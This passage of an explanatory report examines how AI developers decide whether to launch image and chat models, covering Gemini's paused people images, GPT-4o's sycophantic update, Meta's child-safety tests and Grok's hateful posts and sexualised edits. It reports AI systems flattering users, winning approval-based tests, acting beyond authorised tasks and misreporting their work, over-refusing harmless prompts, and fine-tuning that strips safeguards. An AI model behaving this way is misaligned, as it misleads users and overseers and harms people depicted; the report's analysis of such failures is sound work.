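Imagen is good evidence that a company can withhold a model partly over stereotyping, but weaker evidence that a company would do so for stereotyping alone, because potential misuse and the contents of the training data also counted against release. Imagen was also a research project, so withholding it was probably easier than delaying a product customers expected.

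### Google pauses Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using a later model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks it had stopped the app from generating pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

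Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained what had gone wrong. The company had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world. But Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, identified two faults:

- Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce one.
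- The model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it took them to be sensitive.

He wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced exactly that, as should requests about particular cultures or periods of history.

Measures of variety could not have caught either fault. The tuning that produced Black Nazi soldiers would have raised Gemini's entropy, and the calculation leaves out pictures that the model refuses to draw. Historical prompts would probably have exposed the first fault, and requests that named different groups the second. Raghavan didn't say which tests the feature had passed before launch, so it isn't clear whether Google skipped these tests, ran too few of them or ignored the results.

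Raghavan promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before its return, but he didn't say what standard it would have to meet. He also said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about six months later, in August 2024, starting with paying users who wrote in English. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had made technical improvements, built better evaluation sets, carried out red teaming and written clear product principles. Gemini still wouldn't generate photorealistic, identifiable individuals or any minors. Google had done the further testing it set as a condition in February, but it published no scores that would let outsiders judge the improvement.

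### What developers report now

Google and OpenAI have since published less about representation in the cards for their image models. In its May 2025 card for Imagen 4, Google DeepMind listed representation among the subjects of its assurance evaluations but didn't give the results.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) don't mention representation. All three mention assurance evaluations but don't list the subjects those evaluations cover.

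| Card | Date | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Seven tables of results |
| Google DeepMind, Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Named as a subject of independent tests, without results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Not named |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Not named |
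| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Not named |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Not named |

This doesn't prove that Google stopped testing. The newer cards refer readers to the underlying models' cards for more details, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) in turn refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for some details. Google's red teams may also still check for skewed portrayal.

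But the cards do cover related qualities. Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for "historically accurate scenes" and says it measured the variety of artistic styles. It doesn't report how varied the people in the images are, or whether the generator still makes mistakes like those of February 2024.

The change at OpenAI is easier to see because the company had published so much. In March 2025, OpenAI said its future work on gender would focus on raising entropy and the share of mixed prompts, which it called key metrics for measuring progress. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 include neither. OpenAI divides the Images 2.5 results into nine categories, such as hate, self-harm and political content. A set of 20 doctors who are all men would not count as unsafe in any of them. Someone choosing an image generator in late 2026 can't tell from these cards whether OpenAI's newest model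 draws women more often than its 2025 model did.

None of these cards explains why the subject disappeared.

### Whether a representation failure should block a launch

A gate needs a line between passing and failing, and there is no agreement on where to draw it for representation. OpenAI wrote that its figures didn't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race, and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. It hoped eventually to adapt details left out of the prompt to the user's location. That would narrow the disagreement, but an image of a doctor for a user in London could still reflect London's doctors, Britain's doctors or the people of London.

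A pass mark could also make the model worse. The quickest way for engineers to raise an entropy score is to vary the people in every picture, which can go wrong if they don't allow for exceptions, as happened with Gemini. Besides, a user who dislikes the default can ask for something else in a few words.

That remedy works for the user's own picture, but not for the pictures made by people who accept the default without thinking. It also doesn't help when a model ignores the request, as Gemini apparently did.

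People who disagree about the best balance can still agree that some balances are bad. Suppose the baselines that people defend for doctors range from 30 to 60 percent women. If a model draws 20 doctors and none is a woman, the 95 percent upper bound on its share of women is about 14 percent, below every baseline. A model that drew 30 percent women would produce 20 men in less than one in 1,000 sets of 20, so this test would rarely fail a model that met the lowest baseline.

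Google didn't need to know the ideal balance to make its own decisions either. In 2022 its researchers could see that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin, without knowing exactly what the right share was. In 2024 nobody needed population statistics to see that the pictures contradicted history or the user's request.

An absolute threshold on variety would probably have blocked an improvement in March 2025. For 54 percent of the prompts that asked for one person, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same gender. A limit of, say, 25 percent would have blocked GPT-4o and left users with DALL·E 3, for which the figure was 65 percent. A non-regression test on variety would have let GPT-4o through. A separate comparison for each group would have flagged the drop in pictures of East Asian people, so someone would have had to explain or fix it before launch.

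For failures with a clear right answer, this objection disappears, and an absolute threshold makes sense. A reasonable set of rules for an image generator might look like this:

| Failure | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses or ignores a group named in the prompt | The same scenes with each group named | Fixed limit for every group |
| The people contradict a clear historical setting | Prompts whose answers historians agree on | Fixed limit |
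| A harmless request produces a dehumanising picture | Review by people, including members of the group | One confirmed case blocks |
| The model draws some groups less well | Defects counted for each group | Largest acceptable gap between groups |
| Open prompts nearly always give the same kind of person | At least 20 pictures per prompt | No regression against a fixed earlier model |
| The overall share of a group is arguable | Counts across all open prompts | Publish the figures, no pass mark |

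To test the limit on named groups, a developer could make 475 varied requests per group and allow one failure, which would rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. The test should include groups that testers might not think of as vulnerable, since Gemini's apparent refusals concerned white people. The historical prompts should check for errors in both directions, such as a Black founding father and a white Zulu king.

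Raters may find some faces more attractive than others, so in the quality test they can count defects, such as extra fingers or misshapen eyes, instead of saying which picture they prefer. If 10 percent of the pictures of each group have a defect and the largest acceptable gap is 3 percentage points, the developer needs about 1,240 pictures of each group for an 80 percent chance of passing. That is practical for a handful of groups but not for every combination of race, age and disability, so the developer has to decide which comparisons matter most.

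These rules still leave room for disagreement, because somebody has to choose the historians, the groups and the limits. A company under political pressure could choose them to suit its critics. But a written list of prompts at least lets people see what a model must get right, which a general promise of "balanced" pictures doesn't.

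## Who signs off, and what happens when the evidence conflicts

Written rules don't stop a launch unless somebody enforces them. That person has to read the results, decide whether they break a rule, and have enough authority to delay a product that colleagues have spent months building. The decision is easy when a model fails badly, but much harder when the automated scores look fine and experienced testers are uneasy.

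### Who decides and who advises

Five large developers have published rules on who approves a new model. The table draws on Google DeepMind's Imagen 4 model card (May 2025), Google's progress report of February 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (both February 2025), and the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

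| Company | Who decides | Who advises or supplies evidence | Do these rules cover content harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum; in the 2025 card, the Responsibility and Safety Council | Evaluators from outside the development team | Yes, including child safety and representation |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The Safety Advisory Group | No |
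| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision | No |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Reviewers from several disciplines | No |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal teams and outside experts | No |

The OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic frontier frameworks cover dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that dehumanised an ethnic group could pass every test in them. The four companies also test for content harms, but say much less about who can stop a launch over the results.

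Google is clearer about who decides. The Imagen 4 card describes a council that reviews all the tests from a project, including those on child safety and representation, "to make release decisions". In the 2026 report, the Launch Review forum approves model releases. It may have replaced the council or may work under it. In both accounts, evaluators outside the development team supply evidence but have no vote. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, but it only makes recommendations and focuses on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, so it would be unlikely to consider a set of demeaning pictures.

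OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the committee as having final approval over safety decisions and reports that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, joined it in September 2026. Either way, the committee can stop a launch, but it is unlikely to look at a two-point rise in hateful images unless somebody brings it up.

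A review body also has power only if product teams wait for its decision. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

Ordinary employees usually cannot stop a release. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw its image generator, Copilot Designer. He had found that it drew sexualised women and violent scenes in response to harmless prompts. Microsoft kept the tool available and blocked some of the prompts after CNBC reported his complaint.

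### OpenAI overrules its testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Few companies have described a mistaken sign-off in as much detail as OpenAI did in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), though sycophancy isn't one of the three failures covered here.

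Before each update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI said a model had to pass its safety evaluations before launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception and false statements mainly tracked progress and didn't block a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

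For this update, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it and there was no launch test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' concerns, and it launched because users had responded well.

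The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. That is right, and OpenAI's account contains a more specific reason to distrust the A/B test. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test also used those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures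 approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was sound.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 15 percent of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 31 percent

Suppose the A/B test also comes out well. If faulty updates are as likely as sound ones to do well in it, the chance that this update is faulty is still 31 percent. If they are only half as likely, the chance falls to about 18 percent, which would still justify a few days' delay to investigate.

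Hateful or sexually exploitative output could even count in the new model's favour in an A/B test, because the user may have wanted it.

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B test results were good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early test phase for volunteers.

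In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and one about reporting what it had done.

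This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a valuable launch because of a regression, but much weaker evidence that it would do so over hate or sexual images. When GPT-6 Astra scored worse than its predecessor on hateful answers to prompts with images, OpenAI judged the drop statistically insignificant and released the model.

### Meta's unlaunched chatbot

Meta tested a chatbot product in 2025 and found that it usually failed to protect children. The results became public only because New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company over child safety and obtained its internal documents. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, presented them as an expert witness in February 2026, in testimony covered by Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). A Meta report dated 6 June 2025 gave these failure rates:

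| Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company's red-teaming results were the reason it had not launched the product, and that this was why it tested products.

If that account is complete, the gate worked. The rates come from red teaming, so ordinary users would probably have seen far fewer failures, but a product that fails two thirds of tests on child exploitation shouldn't reach the public. Almost any threshold would have stopped this product, so the case is little evidence of how strict Meta is. A failure rate of 2 percent would have tested the company's judgement much better, and outsiders don't know what Meta would have done then. The second category also pools hate with violent and sexual crimes, so it doesn't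 show how often the chatbot produced hate.

Other documents from the lawsuit concern chatbots that Meta did launch. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes a January 2026 court filing, which alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions although safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. If the allegation is correct, Zuckerberg overruled the safety staff, who could only advise him.

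At the New Mexico trial, Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026)). That makes sense as a defence of Facebook and Instagram against a charge of deception, but it would be a poor reason to approve a chatbot, because a warning to parents doesn't make the product safer for a child.

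### A standard that passed review

A gate can also fail because the rule itself is wrong. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably produce. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

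The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One example of acceptable output was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable.

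Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children. Stone said these examples were wrong and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised the passage on race when Reuters published its story.

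So many departments approved these passages that it is hard to believe they were just a drafter's mistake. Each department probably checked a long document for its own concerns, lawyers for liability and engineers for clarity, and assumed somebody else was checking whether the rules were acceptable. Another signature wouldn't have solved that. It would have been better to make one named person responsible for the rules on children and to show those rules to a few outside child-safety specialists.

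The case also affects how to read Meta's test results, because a violation rate counts only what the policy forbids. It isn't clear which rules Meta used for the tests of June 2025, when these standards were still in force. If it used these standards, a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could have passed, and the 66.8 percent would leave out romantic conversations that most parents would count as failures.

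### Pressure to launch

Companies compete to release models first, which puts pressure on the people who test them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its May launch, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

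Both reports mainly concerned tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's reply is partly right, since a computer can run 6,300 prompts and grade the answers in hours. But it can't speed up a panel of people from a targeted group, native speakers writing prompts in Yoruba, or a tester who talks to the model for a week and starts to feel that something is off. When a company halves the time for testing, it probably loses most of this human work and keeps the automated scores, which looked good before the sycophantic update.

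Meta has automated part of the review. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its privacy and social risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering this even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex ones.

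Using a questionnaire to decide which changes a person reviews could improve safety if it gives reviewers more time for the difficult cases. But it depends on how teams describe their own changes. A team that adds photo editing to an image generator may honestly call it a small change to an approved product, even though it should trigger a new test for fake nudes. A safer system would have a fixed list of changes that a person always reviews, whatever the team answers.

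Late publication is another sign of haste. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it told Fortune the model had been through pre-release testing. The six-page card came out weeks later. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available.

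A late card doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. But if the results were good enough to approve a launch, somebody must already have written them down, and Google could have published a short version the same day. A company can prevent such delays by making publication of the card a condition of launch.

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises. He wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected most to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Constantin (2026) reports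 in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, whose layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the reply some support. But Robinson was complaining about how carefully the company prepares every launch, and cancelling one doesn't resolve that complaint.

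Robinson was mainly worried about very capable systems escaping control, and his argument applies to some content failures more than others. It is reasonable to release a chatbot and correct its skewed portraits of doctors later, but not to take the same approach with fake nudes, because the victims can't get the pictures back.

KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other staff may now hesitate to object to a launch.

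### A decision sheet for an image model

A company can make its release rules harder to bend by putting them on one sheet with the test results and the names of the people who sign off. Suppose a company wants to replace the image model in its chatbot and gets the results below four days before the planned launch. This example and its figures are invented.

| Result | Rule written before testing | Outcome | Who may grant an exception |
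|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse filter: an authorised body reports recall of at least 93% for every group of children | At least 90% for every group | Pass | Nobody |
| Sexual edits of volunteers' photographs: 4 in 6,300 attempts reached the user | At most 2 in 6,300, to rule out a rate above 0.1% | Fail | Nobody |
| Hate: the autograder found no dehumanising pictures in 30,000 ordinary requests, but two testers say that pictures of one religious minority look like caricatures | One confirmed case blocks, and a tester's written warning holds the launch until a panel has reviewed it | Undecided | Nobody may skip the panel |
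| Variety: the share of prompts that give only one gender in 20 pictures rose by 4 points, with an upper bound of 6 | Upper bound of at most 5 points | Fail | The head of safety, for up to 90 days |

The company doesn't launch, because the model failed the test on sexual edits and nobody may grant an exception for that. The product manager points out that 4 failures in 6,300 is about 0.06 percent, which is below the limit of 0.1 percent. But a rule written before the test quickly settles the argument. It requires the company to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and with four failures the upper bound is about 0.15 percent.

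The warning about caricatures goes to a panel made up mostly of members of the religious minority. They review the pictures that worried the testers and 200 others picked at random, and agree that some are unflattering but none is dehumanising. The review delays the company by two days and shows that the testers were wrong this time, so the result becomes a pass.

The head of safety grants an exception for variety because users can still ask for a woman or a man, and she gives the engineers 90 days to fix the problem. The exception covers only this version of the model. Once the engineers strengthen the safeguards against sexual edits, the model needs new tests with new prompts, and she has to decide again. The company could also launch without photo editing.

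The person who grants exceptions shouldn't run the product or earn a bonus for launching it on time. The chief executive can still pressure her, since he can dismiss her, so the safest rule for the worst failures is that nobody can grant an exception. If the chief executive thinks the limit on sexual edits is too strict, he can ask the board to change it for future models, but not for the one that has just failed.

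The record of the decision should include:

- the exact versions of the model, its filters and the autograder
- every count, with the number of prompts and any earlier attempts
- the text of each rule and the date when somebody approved it
- the name of the person who decided, and any objections in the objectors' own words
- the reason for each exception and the date it expires
- the planned launch date and who set it

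The record should include the launch date so that a later reviewer can check whether the company grants more exceptions when a deadline is close. It should also include the testers' objections. After a year or two, staff can compare those warnings with what users experienced and work out how often the testers were right, which OpenAI had to guess in April 2025.

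## Staged rollout, later changes and withdrawal

A sign-off covers one version of a product for one group of users. The company can then widen the group in stages, checking the results before each stage. After launch, it may also change the product in ways that invalidate earlier test results, or it may have to withdraw the product.

Microsoft's *Operate a responsible generative AI solution* advises developers to release first to a restricted group of users, to find problems before a wider audience does. Many models never reach the last stage below, in which the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) for anyone to download and run.

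| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer should establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Child-safety refusals and filters work, and somebody reads the logs |
| Trusted testers | Chosen outsiders | The product meets every threshold for sexual exploitation |
| Limited preview | A capped number of the public | It has passed the tests for hate and over-refusal, and staff have practised switching it off |
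| General release | Everyone the product is meant for | The preview revealed no serious failure that the tests had missed |
| Open weights | Anyone, permanently | The model is acceptable without filters and after other people have retrained it |

The exploitation thresholds come early because a trusted tester who holds a grudge against a colleague needs only one picture of that person to make an exploitative image with a photo editor. Red teamers who work with volunteers' photographs don't pose that risk, so they can start before the trusted testers.

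OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text model, in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, for fear that people would use the others to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. The delay gave outsiders time to study the model, but OpenAI couldn't undo a release once people had downloaded the files.

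OpenAI kept its image generator DALL·E 2 on its own computers. It gave a few hundred people access in April 2022 and opened the service to everyone in September. In May, it reported that users had made 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05 percent of the images downloaded or shared had been flagged, and reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags, a violation rate of at most 0.015 percent. This was weak evidence of how people would use the model after a general release, because OpenAI had chosen the early users and they risked losing accounts that were hard to get.

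### Learning from real use

Supporters of early release argue that no test can imitate millions of users. Staff at Google tested Gemini's pictures of people before launch, and staff at OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the public quickly exposed the faults in both. Real use also shows how often people send risky requests. Supporters add that gradual release gives schools, lawmakers and the public time to adapt while the models are still fairly weak.

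The main objection to a staged rollout is that the company learns from it while other people are harmed. Drug companies also learn by exposing people to risk, but their volunteers consent, and doctors stop the trial if too many fall ill. An early user of an image editor has at least accepted its terms, but the woman in the photograph he uploads hasn't agreed to anything. A smaller rollout only reduces her chance of being harmed.

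Even a small rollout of one of the largest products can be dangerous. People make 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, so a trial on 1 percent of them would cover 30 million images a week. If one image in 100,000 were a fake nude of a real person, the trial would produce 300 in its first week.

Staged rollout works best for representation failures. A preview yields thousands of pictures from real requests, and staff can count who appears in them while the harm is still small and easy to correct. In July 2022, OpenAI used reports of biased pictures from early DALL·E 2 users when it changed how the model determined people's appearance. Staging also reveals over-refusals, because users complain when the model refuses legitimate requests.

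A staged rollout is a useful supplement to pre-launch testing for hate. Users will often report a racist answer to a homework question, and new slang or an unexpected political event may expose something the testers missed. Staff also have to sample the logs, because users who asked for a racist answer won't report it.

A developer must not use a staged rollout to find out whether a product makes sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The users who cause these failures hide them, and the victims can't get the pictures back. The developer should still monitor for such images after launch, but as a backup to a test the product has already passed.

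### Open weights

Someone who downloads a model can run it without its filters and can undo its refusals with a little more training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They had to use OpenAI's retraining service, where the company could watch for abuse, whereas nobody monitors a user who retrains an open model at home.

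A developer can't recall a model once its weights are released. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, warns in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) that developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build from released weights. The guidance suggests offering a model through a controlled service before publishing its weights. It also relays advice to hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because less can be done after release, but it doesn't specify how much higher.

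A rough calculation gives an idea:

expected violations = failure rate × requests per day × days until repair

Suppose a company repairs a fault in its hosted model in three days, but copies of a faulty open model stay in use for three years (1,095 days). With equal daily use, the open model would need a failure rate 365 times lower to cause the same number of violations. If the limit for the hosted model is 0.1 percent, the limit for the open model would be about one in 365,000, and a developer would need about 1.1 million tests without a failure to show that the model meets it. Even then, the result would apply only to users who had not changed the safeguards.

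A lower rate is therefore the wrong kind of threshold for the worst misuse of open weights. Developers should find out what the model can do after someone has removed the filters and retrained it cheaply. Partnership on AI describes a test in which evaluators retrain the model to behave as badly as possible. Developers can run this test for hateful text and, with volunteers' photographs, for sexual edits of adults, but for CSAM they have to rely on indirect evidence.

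OpenAI applied this kind of test to gpt-oss, the open text models it released in August 2025, but for only some risks. It had postponed the launch for more safety tests, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, pointed out that the company couldn't withdraw the weights after release. OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For hateful and sexual content, it reported only the ordinary tests of refusals and jailbreaks, which reveal little about how a copy would behave after its owner trained the refusals away.

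The failures this report covers apply more directly to FLUX.2 [dev], an open image generator and editor that the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025. According to its model card, the company filtered pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, trained the model to resist abuse, and had outsiders evaluate it for CSAM and NCII before release. The licence requires users to run filters or review the output themselves, which may influence a business with lawyers but won't stop someone who wants to make nude pictures of a neighbour.

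A workable rule would keep an image generator's weights private if cheap retraining lets it produce fake nudes that are more convincing or easier to make than those from a fixed set of older open models. A rule against every model that can be retrained to draw nudity would end open image models, because almost any image generator can learn to do so.

The case for withholding weights is weaker for hate and representation failures than for exploitation. Partnership on AI thinks openness probably adds little to the risk of toxicity or bias in finished applications, because their developers need safeguards with closed models too. This argument is reasonable for companies building honest products, but not for propagandists. Openness can even help with representation, because outsiders can count how often a model portrays different groups and retrain it if, for example, it draws every doctor as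 a man.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

A product's behaviour can also change without a new model. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off the replies that afternoon.

Four days later the company apologised and explained that the language model had not changed. At about 11 p.m. in California on 7 July, engineers had updated code that feeds instructions to the X account. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok copied them. The faulty code ran for 16 hours. xAI said it had used experiments to find the responsible lines, then removed them and rebuilt the system.

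A line that xAI added to Grok's published system prompt a few days before the incident may also have contributed. It encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it on 8 July. Whether or not that line played a part, the fault came from a few sentences of instructions, so a gate that tested only new models would have missed it.

xAI had already promised better controls. In May 2025 Grok had started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its prompt. The company then promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. If the July update looked like a change to code rather than to the prompt, reviewers may not have realised that it needed the same check.

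A short automated test would probably have caught the problem with the Grok update. If the update made Grok write something hateful in 5 percent of replies to heated threads, a test of 100 such threads would have had a 99 percent chance of producing at least one hateful reply. But the test has to include whole threads, because Grok was copying what other users had written. The main refusal test in xAI's card for Grok 4.20, published nine months later, still consists of single requests.

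The European Commission asked X about the antisemitic posts on 19 September 2025, according to a Commission statement carried by IT-Online.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X let its users have Grok edit pictures posted on the site, including other people's. Users could request an edit by replying to a post, and Grok would publish the result. There had been a warning in August, when a reporter for The Verge tried the "spicy" mode of xAI's video generator and got topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

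On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs.

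The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces some of the CCDH's counts.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
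| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH, which also used AI, counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, including 101 of children. Applying that rate to all 4.6 million images gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen that range.

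Neither estimate is a count of illegal images. The CCDH counted images of people in swimwear, and neither group could check who had consented or whether every person was real. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) goes too far in describing all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. But the scale would be extraordinary even if most of the images were harmless. If only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million showed a real woman who hadn't consented, Grok would have published 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, held 43,000 videos at its peak.

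On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users (The Independent gives the date as 9 January). This greatly reduced the number of images but didn't make the function safer. On 14 January X said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

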